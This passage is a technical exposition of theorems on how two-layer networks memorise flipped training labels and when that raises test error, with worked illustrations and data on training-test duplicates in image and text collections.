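The signal coefficient never falls in the table, but *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* does not rule out a fall in general. Kou and colleagues avoid this problem because all examples keep similar influence in their setting, but here the influences become too unequal.

Han and colleagues need to show that the signal coefficient never becomes negative, and they argue by contradiction. When the signal coefficient falls, the margins of the clean examples fall and those of the flipped examples rise, so the clean examples regain influence and the flipped ones lose it. If the flip rate is small enough, the clean examples eventually outweigh the flipped ones and the signal coefficient starts to grow again.

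To see why this must happen, we can suppose that the signal coefficient has fallen to zero. Each example's margin then equals its noise coefficient. The flipped examples had more influence while the signal was positive, so they have larger noise coefficients, and therefore now have larger margins and less influence. Because they are also in the minority, the next update must increase the signal coefficient. This reasoning treats all clean examples as alike and all flipped examples as alike, and it requires steps small enough that the coefficient can't jump well below zero in one step. The published argument is less explicit and includes no calculation of how far the signal can fall before it recovers, or how small the flip rate has to be.

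The coefficients also have an upper limit, proportional to $\log T^*$, where $T^*$ is the maximum number of training steps. Once an example's margin is large enough, its influence falls below $2/T^*$, so even $T^*$ further steps would add very little. For the flipped examples, this part of the proof is somewhat circular. Han and colleagues consider only those whose noise coefficient ends up larger than the signal coefficient, arguing that the training loss could not otherwise become small. But their proof that the loss becomes small uses the upper limit.

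### Why the training loss reaches zero

Theorem 4.2 describes the end of training. For any target $\epsilon>0$, however small, there is a step $t^*$ between $T_1$ and

$$T^*=\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{nm}{\eta\,\epsilon\,\sigma^2 d}\right)$$

at which the training loss is at most $\epsilon$. The tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Apart from those, $T^*$ is $T_1/\epsilon$, so a target ten times lower may take ten times as long. The theorem makes two statements about the training examples at step $t^*$:

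1. All clean examples have margins of at least zero.
2. A constant fraction of the training set consists of flipped examples with positive margins, whose average noise coefficient is larger than the average signal coefficient opposing it.

A third part gives the lower bound on the test error.

To prove that the loss becomes small, Han and colleagues compare the network with a set of weights that they write down themselves:

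$$w^*_{j,r}=w^{(0)}_{j,r}+5\log(2/\epsilon)\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_i=j}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

This reference solution contains no signal except what the random starting weights contribute. Each filter has the same large noise coefficient, about 26 for $\epsilon=0.01$, on every example whose observed label matches the filter's side of the network. The solution is the network version of the earlier rule that reproduced all 100 labels by identifying each example from its noise patch.

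The first step is to check that the reference solution fits the data well. At any time after $T_1$, at least 40% of the filters on the side of an example's observed label are active on its noise patch. If we keep this pattern but replace the weights with the reference weights, the active filters contribute at least $0.4\times5\log(2/\epsilon)=2\log(2/\epsilon)$ to the example's margin. The starting weights and the small overlaps between patches reduce the margin by at most $\log(2/\epsilon)$, so at least $\log(2/\epsilon)$ remains. The loss is therefore at most $\log(1+\epsilon/2)$, which is less than $\epsilon/2$.

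The second step is to show that training moves the network towards the reference solution. With the active filters held fixed, the output is a linear function of the weights, and the logistic loss is a convex function of the output. For a convex function, a small gradient step from a worse point reduces the distance to any better one. Write $W^{(t)}$ for all the weights at step $t$ and $L$ for the training loss. Han and colleagues obtain

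$$\|W^{(t)}-W^*\|^2-\|W^{(t+1)}-W^*\|^2\ \ge\ \eta\,\big(L(W^{(t)})-\epsilon\big).$$

Each step therefore reduces the squared distance by more than $\eta\epsilon$ as long as the loss is above $2\epsilon$. The squared distance is at most about $nm/(\sigma^2d)$ at $T_1$, up to logarithmic factors, and it cannot become negative, so the loss must reach $2\epsilon$ before $T^*$. Using $\epsilon/2$ in place of $\epsilon$ throughout the argument gives the theorem. The argument shows that the loss reaches the target at least once, but not that it stays there.

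The high dimension also means that memorising an example takes only a small change to the weights. To give a filter a response of 26 to a noise patch, training has to move the filter a distance of only $26/(\sigma\sqrt d)$ along that patch, and this distance shrinks as $d$ grows.

The guarantee on training time is very loose. With the numbers from the worked example and $\epsilon=0.01$, the squared distance is about 350, so the upper bound on the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.02 is about 350,000. In the simplified calculation behind the table, a little over 200 steps are enough.

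The network also doesn't have to end up at the reference solution. The proof uses that solution only to measure progress, and many other sets of weights fit the training data equally well. The trained network may therefore keep its signal even though the reference solution has none.

### How many wrong labels does the network fit?

Part 1 of the theorem follows from Lemma 5.1 because neither part of a clean example's margin can turn negative. The noise coefficient on the observed label's side never decreases, and the signal coefficient never drops below zero. In this part of the proof, Han and colleagues take the noise coefficients at $T_1$ to be at least 2, although the constants that complete their Stage I proof give only about 0.03. The argument still holds, because it only needs a value clearly above the approximation error.

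Part 2 is another proof by contradiction. Suppose that, for a constant fraction $\tau'$ of the training set, the examples are flipped and the noise coefficient exceeds the signal coefficient by no more than some constant $C$. Each of these examples then has a margin of at most about $C$, and a loss of at least about $\log(1+e^{-C})$. The training loss is an average over all examples, so it must be at least

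$$\tau'\log(1+e^{-C}),$$

which is a positive constant. But the theorem has already shown that the loss can be as small as we like. The last line of the published calculation replaces this constant with $\tau'\log2$, which is correct only for margins of zero or less. Since any positive constant produces the contradiction, the slip doesn't affect the result.

The same reasoning gives a more precise count than the theorem does. An unfitted example has a loss of at least $\log2$, and with a training loss of $\epsilon$ the losses of all $n$ examples add up to $\epsilon n$. The number of examples that the network has not fitted is therefore at most

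$$\frac{\epsilon n}{\log 2}.$$

For 100 training examples with 10 wrong labels, a loss of 0.1 allows up to 14 unfitted examples, so the network might not have fitted any of the wrong labels. At a loss of 0.01, at most one example can be unfitted. For 50,000 examples with 5,000 wrong labels, a loss of 0.01 allows at most 721 unfitted examples, so the network must have memorised at least 85% of the wrong labels. As the loss approaches zero, this minimum share approaches 100%.

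The theorem guarantees only that the network fits some constant fraction of the flipped examples, which could be small, but its convergence result implies that the network fits nearly all of them. The lower bound on test error depends on the network fitting flipped examples by a clear margin, and the count extends to that case. An example with a margin of 1 or less has a loss of at least 0.31, so at a training loss of 0.01, at most 3 of 100 examples can have margins that small.

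A network can memorise nearly all of the wrong labels without fitting the training data perfectly. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels after 200 passes through the data, although none reached 99.9% training accuracy.

### What the fitted network has learned

Han and colleagues do not calculate the proportions of signal and memorisation at the end of training. A simpler model, not from their paper, gives an idea of them. In this model, a linear classifier replaces the network. It adds the two patches of an input and takes the inner product of the sum with a single weight vector $w$. We assume that the signal and all the noise patches are exactly perpendicular to one another, that every noise patch has squared length $\sigma^2d$, and that both classes have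 flip rate $\tau$.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns such a classifier towards the max-margin solution, which is the shortest $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Write the signal coefficient as $\gamma$ and the noise coefficients, counted in the direction of the observed labels, as $\rho_i$. The squared length to minimise is

$$\|w\|^2=\frac{\gamma^2}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\rho_i^2}{\sigma^2d}.$$

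A clean example has the margin $\gamma+\rho_i$ and a flipped one $\rho_i-\gamma$. If all margins equal 1, then $\rho_i$ is $1-\gamma$ for clean examples and $1+\gamma$ for flipped ones. Substituting these values and multiplying by $\sigma^2d/n$ leaves a function of $\gamma$ alone:

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{s}+(1-\tau)(1-\gamma)^2+\tau(1+\gamma)^2,\qquad s=n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

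$$\gamma=\frac{s(1-2\tau)}{1+s}.$$

This is always less than 1, so every noise coefficient is positive. That confirms the assumption of equal margins, because if a classifier had a larger margin on some example, we could make it shorter by reducing that example's noise coefficient.

In this situation, every training example helps to determine the classifier, which *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) calls support proliferation. It is harder to guarantee when the patches are only nearly perpendicular. For noise of standard deviation 1, *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) proves that it occurs in data with wrong labels under conditions that include $d>n\|\mu\|^2$. This inequality corresponds to $s<1$, so the theorem does not cover the stronger signals in the table below.

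| Flip rate | $s$ | Signal coefficient | Noise coefficient, clean | Noise coefficient, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | no limit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.19 |

The second row has the signal strength and flip rate from the simulation by Han and colleagues. A clean example gets about three quarters of its margin from the signal and the rest from its noise patch. A flipped example needs a noise coefficient of 1.76, of which 0.76 cancels the signal. The flipped examples make up a tenth of the training set but account for about four fifths of the squared length of $w$. A stronger signal makes the clean examples depend less on their noise patches and the flipped ones depend more on theirs, but it doesn't prevent memorisation.

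These proportions also apply to the simplified network calculation in the first table. As in the max-margin solution, the signal coefficient always equals $s$ times the difference between $(1-\tau)$ times the clean noise coefficient and $\tau$ times the flipped one. The margins grow without limit, and the relative differences between them shrink. At step 35, a flipped example's noise coefficient is 6 times that of a clean one, and the ratio tends towards 7.4. A real ReLU network may not follow this calculation exactly, because its filters differ and some can switch on or off.

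The fitted classifier thus contains both the true pattern and a list of exceptions to it. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) similarly describes the max-margin classifier as the sum of a signal component and an overfitting component.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports a similar mixture in two-layer networks that had learned modular addition from training data with some wrong answers. Each hidden unit's weights formed a pattern over the possible inputs and outputs, which the researchers split into waves of different frequencies. They then kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network answered almost all test questions correctly, while the discarded frequencies held most of the memorised mistakes.

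Separating whole units into one group for the rule and another for the mistakes worked less well, which suggests that individual units contributed to both. The filters in Han and colleagues' model do too. Each filter has a signal coefficient and noise coefficients for many individual examples, so deleting filters cannot cleanly remove the memorised labels. Removing the filters' components along the noise patches would cleanly remove them, but this requires knowing which part of each input is noise.

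## Why is the test error bounded below by the flip rate?

A network that has memorised wrong labels doesn't necessarily make mistakes on new inputs. Each noise patch identifies one training example, so what the network learned about that patch matters only if a test input contains something similar. The third part of Theorem 4.2 in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* concerns test inputs that do. At step $t^*$, when the training loss has reached its target, the test error on these inputs satisfies

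$$P\big(y f(W^{(t^*)},x)<0\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\min(\tau_+,\tau_-).$$

If 10% of the training labels in each class are wrong, the theorem guarantees errors on at least 5% of test inputs, even though the test labels are all correct.

### Test inputs that reuse training noise

To draw a test input, Han and colleagues choose a true label $y$ and, separately, one of the $n$ training examples, all with equal probability. The input is then

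$$x=(y\mu,\ \xi_i+\zeta),\qquad \zeta\sim N(0,\sigma^2I_d),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise patch of the chosen training example and $\zeta$ is new noise. Half the time, the true label of the test input matches that of the chosen example. The two then contain the same signal, and the test input is simply a copy of training example $i$ with noise added. In the other half of cases, the test input combines the signal of one class with a noise patch from the other. If the inputs were photographs, half of the test set would be grainy copies of training photographs. The other half would show, for instance, a car in front of the background from a photograph of an aeroplane.

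Han and colleagues present this as a model of spurious features, which occur in both training and test data but have no causal connection to the label. A typical spurious feature, such as snow in pictures of wolves, occurs in many training examples and is more common in one class than another. But each noise patch in this model occurs in only one training example and is unrelated to the true class, so it is more like a duplicated photograph than a common background.

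### From memorised labels to test errors

Consider a test input whose true label is +1. Its signal raises the output by about $\bar\gamma_{+1}$, the average signal coefficient on the positive side of the network. The noise patch changes the output by about $\bar\rho_i$, in the direction of the label that the network saw for training example $i$. There are four possibilities:

| Training example that supplied the noise patch | Probability | Approximate output |
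|---|---|---|
| Positive, clean | $(1-\tau_+)/2$ | $\bar\gamma_{+1}+\bar\rho_i$ |
| Positive, flipped | $\tau_+/2$ | $\bar\gamma_{+1}-\bar\rho_i$ |
| Negative, clean | $(1-\tau_-)/2$ | $\bar\gamma_{+1}-\bar\rho_i$ |
| Negative, flipped | $\tau_-/2$ | $\bar\gamma_{+1}+\bar\rho_i$ |

For a flipped positive example that the network has fitted, $\bar\rho_i$ is larger than $\bar\gamma_{+1}$, so the output on the test input is negative and the network predicts the wrong label it memorised. Earlier in training, it would have classified the test input correctly.

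The proof counts only these errors. Flipped positive examples make up $\tau_+/2$ of the training set, because half the examples are positive and a fraction $\tau_+$ of those are flipped. The network therefore misclassifies at least $\tau_+/2$ of the positive test inputs and, by the same argument, at least $\tau_-/2$ of the negative ones. The factor of one half in the theorem is the probability that the noise patch comes from an example of the test input's own class.

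If the two classes are equally common among the test inputs, the overall error is at least the average of the two bounds:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\tau_+}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\tau_-}{2}=\frac{\tau_++\tau_-}{4}.$$

This is $\tau/2$ when the flip rates are equal, as in the theorem, and larger when they are unequal. For flip rates of 2% and 30%, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least 1%, while the average is 8%. But the theorem's weaker statement holds for any mixture of positive and negative test inputs.

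### Why the added noise makes little difference

The new noise $\zeta$ is typically as long as $\xi_i$, and their sum is at an angle of about 45 degrees to $\xi_i$, so we might expect the network to treat the altered patch as new.

Adding $\zeta$ to $\xi_i$ barely changes the filters' responses, because $\zeta$ lies almost entirely in directions that have little effect on them. Like any two random patches, $\zeta$ and $\xi_i$ are nearly perpendicular. If each patch has 2,000 numbers, the altered patch's component along $\xi_i$ is typically 98% to 102% of the length of $\xi_i$, so the memorised response hardly changes. The new noise also overlaps slightly with the filters' starting weights, the signal and the other training patches. Han and colleagues bound each of these overlaps using their conditions on the size of the starting weights, the length of the signal and the dimension. With high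 probability, every filter's response changes by less than a small constant.

Because of this small constant, the proof requires the network to fit flipped examples by a clear margin. If $\bar\rho_i$ were only slightly larger than $\bar\gamma_{+1}$, the new noise could change the prediction in either direction.

The max-margin classifier from the previous section, which is not part of their paper, allows a more exact estimate. On a noisy copy of a flipped training example, its output multiplied by the true label is −1 before we add $\zeta$. The new noise adds a Gaussian random amount with standard deviation

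$$\sigma\|w\|=\sqrt{\frac nd\Big[\frac{\gamma^2}{s}+(1-\tau)(1-\gamma)^2+\tau(1+\gamma)^2\Big]}.$$

For the simulation's values of $n=100$, $d=2000$, $s=20$ and $\tau=0.1$, this is 0.14. The noise would have to be seven standard deviations from its mean to correct the prediction.

### How many flipped examples does the bound need?

The published proof has a gap at this point. It shows that the network fits a constant fraction of the flipped examples by a clear margin, but then computes the test error as if the network had fitted all of them. If the flipped examples fitted by a clear margin make up only a share $\tau'$ of the training set, the argument gives a test error of at least $\tau'/2$, which could be much lower than the bound in the theorem.

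The training loss fills most of the gap. By the count in the previous section, at most about $3.2\,\epsilon n$ examples can have margins of 1 or less at a training loss of $\epsilon$. Even if all of them are flipped, the test error is at least about

$$\frac{\tau_++\tau_-}{4}-1.6\,\epsilon .$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, this is 3.4% at a training loss of 0.01 and 4.8% at 0.001. Once $3.2\,\epsilon n$ is below 1, every margin is above 1 and the correction disappears. For 100 examples, this happens when the loss is below about 0.003. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for a small enough loss, except for the tiny probability that $\zeta$ is unusually unfavourable.

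In a real sample of 100 with a flip rate of 0.1, typically 7 to 13 examples are flipped, whereas the proof assumes exactly 10. The bound is half the actual share of flipped examples, so it is typically between 3.5% and 6.5%.

The proof works only for much lower flip rates than this. They appear in the theorem only as constants, but the Stage I argument requires them to be at most $0.02\,c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the smallest influence of any example during that stage. Han and colleagues set $c=0.4$, which allows flip rates of up to about 0.6%, so the guaranteed lower bound on test error is at most 0.3%. The 5% for their simulation comes from applying the same mechanism outside the range the proof covers.

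### When clean examples cause errors too

The theorem gives a lower bound, and the actual error can be far higher. As the table of four possibilities shows, a noise patch from a clean negative example also pushes the output for a positive test input towards −1. This causes an error if $\bar\rho_i$ exceeds $\bar\gamma_{+1}$ for clean examples too.

Han and colleagues do not calculate when this happens, but the max-margin illustration gives a simple condition. Its clean noise coefficient is $1-\gamma$, which is larger than the signal coefficient if $\gamma<\tfrac12$. Substituting $\gamma=s(1-2\tau)/(1+s)$ turns this into

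$$s(1-4\tau)<1.$$

When this inequality holds, every reused patch outweighs the signal, so the classifier outputs the observed label of whichever training example supplied the patch, regardless of the test input's true class. Because that example was chosen at random, the output is correct no more than half the time.

The table below includes the effect of the new noise for $n=100$. In the last column, $s$ stays fixed and $d$ becomes very large, so the new noise has no effect.

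| Flip rate | $s$ | Signal minus clean noise coefficient | Test error, $d=2000$ | Test error, very large $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.52 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.14 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 20 | −0.62 | 50% | 50% |

The first row uses the values from the simulation, and its error is almost half the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.2, the signal still outweighs the clean patches, but by so little that the new noise often reverses the result. In this illustration, the condition holds for every $s$ at flip rates of 0.25 or more, so no signal is strong enough to prevent the coin toss. A ReLU network may have a different threshold, since its filters need not end up in the proportions of the max-margin classifier.

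Correct labels alone do not guarantee a low error on reused noise either. With $\tau=0$, the condition becomes $s<1$. For training without flipped labels, Han and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.4 that the test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac dn\Big(\frac{s^2}{C_D}-1\Big)\Big)$$

for some constant $C_D$, written here in terms of $s$. This is close to zero if $s^2$ is clearly larger than $C_D$, and useless if it is smaller. For a strong enough signal, then, the theory attributes the remaining error on these test inputs to the wrong labels.

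### How often do real test sets contain copies of training inputs?

The lower bound comes entirely from errors on noisy copies of mislabelled training examples, so we can adapt it to other test sets. If a share $q$ of the test inputs are near-copies of a training example, and the network repeats the label it memorised, a flip rate of $\tau$ causes errors on at least $q\tau$ of the test set. For the test distribution in the theorem, $q$ is one half.

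Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, measured this share for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a small network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by hand. Of the 10,000 test images in each collection, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. In most of these pairs, both images came from the same photograph but differed in cropping, colours or scaling. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts about 800 near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 under a looser definition that includes images of the same object in the same pose.

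Other collections have similar rates. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared 20 parts of seven collections and found that usually fewer than 3% of test images had an identical copy in the training data. Up to 7% had a near-identical copy, and up to 10% had one or the other. They used strict similarity thresholds, so the true rates may be higher.

The share can be much larger if nobody groups related images before splitting a collection. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of data-centre hardware pictures, groups near-duplicates and assigns each whole group to either training or testing. With a random split of individual images, 75% of the test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

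| Test set | Share of near-copies | Resulting error at a flip rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.2, Han and colleagues | 50% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, Barz and Denzler | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, looser definition, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* | 8% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Hardware pictures, random split, *E-Waste-Bench* | 75% | 7.5% |

The last figure is probably too high. If a test image has several near-copies in the training set and annotators' mistakes on them are independent, most copies will have the right label. In the theorem, each noise patch occurs only once in training, so there are no correctly labelled copies to offset a mistake.

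For ordinary image collections, test images that copy mislabelled training images would cause errors on less than 1% of the test set at a flip rate of 0.1. Han and colleagues also ran an experiment on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training labels flipped. Barz and Denzler list 102 duplicates for these two classes, about 5% of their test images, so copies of mislabelled images could account for about one percentage point of test error.

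### Do networks repeat memorised labels on near-copies?

When the labels are correct, networks often give a test image the same label as its duplicate in the training set. A ResNet-110 trained by Barz and Denzler made no errors on CIFAR-10 test images that had duplicates in the training set, while its error on the whole test set was 5.3%. On CIFAR-100, the error was 2.9% on duplicates and 26.1% overall.

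ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, contains something close to a natural experiment on wrong labels. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) examined 797 images, out of the 50,000 in the validation set, that also appear in the training set, identical in every pixel but with a different label. Removing these images raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, from 85.56% to 86.51%. We can calculate from these figures that it gave the validation label for only about 27% of the 797 images. The same calculation gives about 44% for OpenCLIP, a model that classifies images without training on ImageNet's labels.

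Many of these pictures show two objects and could reasonably have either label, which explains why both models do badly on them. But EfficientNetV2 is slightly more accurate than OpenCLIP on the validation set as a whole, so its much lower score on the copies suggests that it often repeats the training label. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the scores do not show which wrong answers it gave.

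The evidence for near-copies is more mixed. Kisel and colleagues found another 269 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set, mostly with the same label. EfficientNetV2's accuracy on these images works out at about 80%, below its average, so training on the near-duplicates seems not to have helped. Some pairs show the same object from different angles, and these photographs may be too different for a memorised label to carry over.

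### Shared backgrounds and repeated text

A shared background resembles the other half of the theorem's test inputs, which combine an old noise patch with a new signal. Fixed wildlife cameras produce images with shared backgrounds because each camera records the same scene for months or years. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), 16% to 18% of the held-out images came from the same camera view as a training image, with a different animal or at a different time, despite careful separation of related images before training. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on whole images do much worse at new locations, and that cropping to the animal reduces the problem.

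These networks use the background, but not necessarily in the way the theorem requires. One camera supplies many training images, so its background cannot identify a mislabelled image. If annotators make random mistakes, the correct labels from the same camera will outnumber the wrong ones. A background could still mislead the network if most of the animals in front of it belong to one species, but that would happen with perfect labels too.

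Results on microscope images give another reason not to treat every benefit of shared origin as memorisation. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) trained networks on pictures of single cells cut from larger images. Accuracy rose by 1.73 percentage points when the training data included other cells from the same larger images as the test cells. The gain was nearly the same for test pictures that shared no pixels with any training picture (1.68 points) as for those that overlapped one (1.78 points). The networks must therefore have learned something common to the whole microscope image, whereas the theorem's noise patches have nothing in common with one another.

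Text collections contain a lot of repetition. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The model's developers have since corrected this error. The training data also contained equivalent problems in different words for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming tests. The exact copies are the better comparison with noise patches, because an equivalent problem shares the test problem's method of solution, which makes it more like the signal than like a noise patch.

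Training on exact copies of half of the ZebraLogic questions raised accuracy by 11.5 points on those questions and by 6.5 points on the other half, so less than half of the gain on the repeated questions was specific to them. The copies came with worked answers from a stronger model, and the experiment did not test deliberately wrong answers.

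## Does the lower bound hold when test inputs carry new noise?

Every error that the proof of the lower bound counts comes from a test input with a noise patch from the training set. If we draw all the test patches afresh, those errors disappear, and a fully trained network may classify almost everything correctly. This is easy to miss, because the literature contains several results in which the flip rate limits the test error, and they assume different test sets:

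| Test labels | Noise patches in the test inputs | Consequence of a flip rate $\tau$ in both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped at rate $\tau$ | Any | Every classifier has an expected measured error of at least $\tau$ |
| Correct | Reused from training, with noise added | The fully trained network's error is at least $\tau/2$ |
| Correct | New | The error can be close to zero |

### When the test labels are wrong too

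The limit in the first row has nothing to do with training. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the true label on a share $e$ of inputs, and someone scores it against test labels that are wrong at random with probability $\tau$. The score counts a mistake when the classifier is right and the label wrong, or when the classifier is wrong and the label right:

$$\text{measured error}=\tau(1-e)+(1-\tau)e=\tau+(1-2\tau)e .$$

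With a flip rate of 10%, a classifier with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 14%. If the flip rate differs between classes, the formula holds within each class.

Kou and colleagues score their network this way, so the flip rate $p$ appears in all their bounds on test error. They point out that this limits many standard methods, which bound test error by showing that it stays close to training error. A network that has fitted every observed label has zero training error but a measured test error of at least $p$, so these methods can't be used to prove that it is nearly optimal.

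### The theorem for new noise

Kou and colleagues therefore analysed the trained network directly. Their training data and network are those described earlier, with one flip rate for both classes, and their test inputs contain only new noise patches. Their Theorem 4.2 requires the following, for a sufficiently large constant $C$:

- The dimension $d$ is at least $C\,n\|\mu\|^2\sigma^{-2}\log T^*$ and at least $C\,n^2$ times logarithmic factors.
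- The squared signal length $\|\mu\|^2$ is at least $C\sigma^2\log(n/\delta)$.
- The flip rate $p$ is at most $1/C$.
- The starting weights and the step size are small, and neither $n$ nor the number of filters is more than exponentially larger than the other.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, training then reaches any chosen loss $\epsilon$. At that point, the measured test error depends on the size of $n\|\mu\|^4$ relative to $\sigma^4d$:

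$$\text{measured error}\le p+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{C_2\sigma^4d}\Big)\quad\text{if } n\|\mu\|^4\ge C_1\sigma^4d,$$

$$\text{measured error}\ge p+0.1\quad\text{if } n\|\mu\|^4\le C_3\sigma^4d .$$

The theorem does not specify the constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ or cover the range between the two thresholds. Both bounds still hold if training continues, up to the maximum number of steps $T^*$.

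Overfitting is benign above the upper threshold. The network has fitted the wrong labels, but its measured error is still close to $p$, the best possible value. Below the lower threshold, overfitting is harmful, and the proof shows that the true error is at least 11%. The formula for the measured error then gives a measured error of at least $p+0.1$ if $p$ is below about 4.5%.

The method comes from Cao and colleagues, who found a similar transition with correct labels and a ReLU raised to a power $q>2$. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is large enough, their network reaches a training loss of $\epsilon$ with a test loss of at most $6\epsilon+\exp(-n^2)$. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is too small, the test loss stays above a constant. In their benign case, the network barely memorises the noise patches. They expected flipped labels to change little. The transition does still occur with flipped labels,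 but a network that fits them has to memorise noise patches even in the benign case.

### Why a new patch has so little effect

A filter responds to a memorised noise patch with the full noise coefficient. A new noise patch is nearly perpendicular to all the memorised ones, so each memorised patch contributes little to the filter's response, and these contributions mostly cancel.

We can estimate both responses from the decomposition of the filters. Suppose a filter has a noise coefficient of typical size $\rho$ for each of $n$ examples. Each coefficient multiplies a vector of length about $1/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the memorised part of the filter has length about $\rho\sqrt n/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. The response to a new Gaussian patch is then random, with standard deviation

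$$\sigma\cdot\frac{\rho\sqrt n}{\sigma\sqrt d}=\rho\sqrt{\frac nd}.$$

Kou and colleagues prove that the signal coefficient stays in proportion to the sum of the noise coefficients, which makes it about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\rho=s\rho$. Dividing the signal by the random response gives

$$\frac{s\rho}{\rho\sqrt{n/d}}=s\sqrt{\frac dn},\qquad\text{and squaring this gives}\qquad \frac{s^2d}{n}=\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma^4d}.$$

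The quantity in the theorem is therefore the squared ratio of the signal to the random response. When this ratio is large, the response to a new patch would have to be many standard deviations from its mean to outweigh the signal, which is exponentially rare. In the actual network, the ReLU also gives the wrong side a positive average response to new noise, but this average is of the same order as the random response, so the comparison doesn't change.

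The proof for the harmful case shifts the noise patch by a short vector $v$. Kou and colleagues construct $v$ by adding up the training noise patches whose observed label is positive and scaling the sum down to a length of at most $0.06\sigma$. Adding $v$ to a patch changes the network's output noticeably, because $v$ points along the patches that the positive side has memorised. They show that for any patch $\xi$, the noise response outweighs the signal on at least one of $\xi$, $\xi+v$, $-\xi$ and $-\xi+v$. But $v$ is so short that a shifted Gaussian patch has almost the same distribution as an unshifted one, so the noise outweighs the signal with nearly the same probability on all four. That probability must therefore be at least 22%, and whenever the noise outweighs the signal, one of the two possible true labels leads to a mistake, which gives the 11% bound. The vector $v$ can be that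 short only if $n\|\mu\|^4$ is below the threshold.

Overfitting can be benign even when the signal is weak. It is enough for $s$ to exceed a constant times $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is less than $1/\sqrt n$ when $d$ is larger than $n^2$. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the true pattern first. It may rely mostly on noise patches to fit its training set, and fit right and wrong labels at about the same time, yet still do well on new inputs.

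### The same network on both kinds of test input

The simulation in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* uses $n=100$, $d=2000$, $\|\mu\|=20$ and $\sigma=1$. These values give $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d)=8000$, which suggests benign overfitting when test inputs carry new noise.

We can estimate the error on new noise using the max-margin linear classifier from the earlier sections. At a flip rate of 0.1, its signal coefficient is 0.76, and its response to a new noise patch has a standard deviation of 0.14. The response would have to be about 5.5 standard deviations from its mean to cause a mistake, which has a probability below $10^{-7}$. The same classifier is wrong 5% of the time when test inputs reuse noise from training.

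The next table repeats this calculation for other settings with 100 training examples. All errors are relative to correct test labels.

| Flip rate | $s$ | $d$ | Error on reused noise | Error on new noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2,000 | 5% | below 0.00001% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2,000 | 19% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2,000 | 44% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 2,000 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20,000 | 50% | 0.3% |
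| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 50% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the signal supplies only 7% of a clean example's margin. The classifier does no better than chance on inputs with reused noise, but it gets more than 99% of inputs with new noise right. In the two rows with a flip rate of 0.4, increasing the dimension of each patch tenfold reduces the error on new noise from 19% to 0.3% but does not reduce the error on reused noise.

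The value of 8,000 exaggerates how safe the simulated setting is. Its square root is 89, while the signal in the illustration is only 5.5 standard deviations. The estimate behind the theorem assumes a signal weaker than the memorised noise and becomes inaccurate when $s$ is large. In the illustration, the signal coefficient cannot exceed $1-2\tau$, and the classifier still has to memorise the flipped examples however strong the signal is. Even with an unlimited signal, the ratio would only rise to

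$$\frac{1-2\tau}{2\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}\sqrt{\frac dn}\approx 6.0 .$$

Low error on new noise is inferred for this simulation, not proved. Its $s$ is too large for the theorem of Kou and colleagues to apply, and Han and colleagues prove upper bounds on test error only when training stops at the end of Stage I or no labels are flipped. Under Han and colleagues' conditions, a fully trained filter's response to a new noise patch is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a proof of low error would need to show that the final signal coefficient stays well above that, not just above zero.

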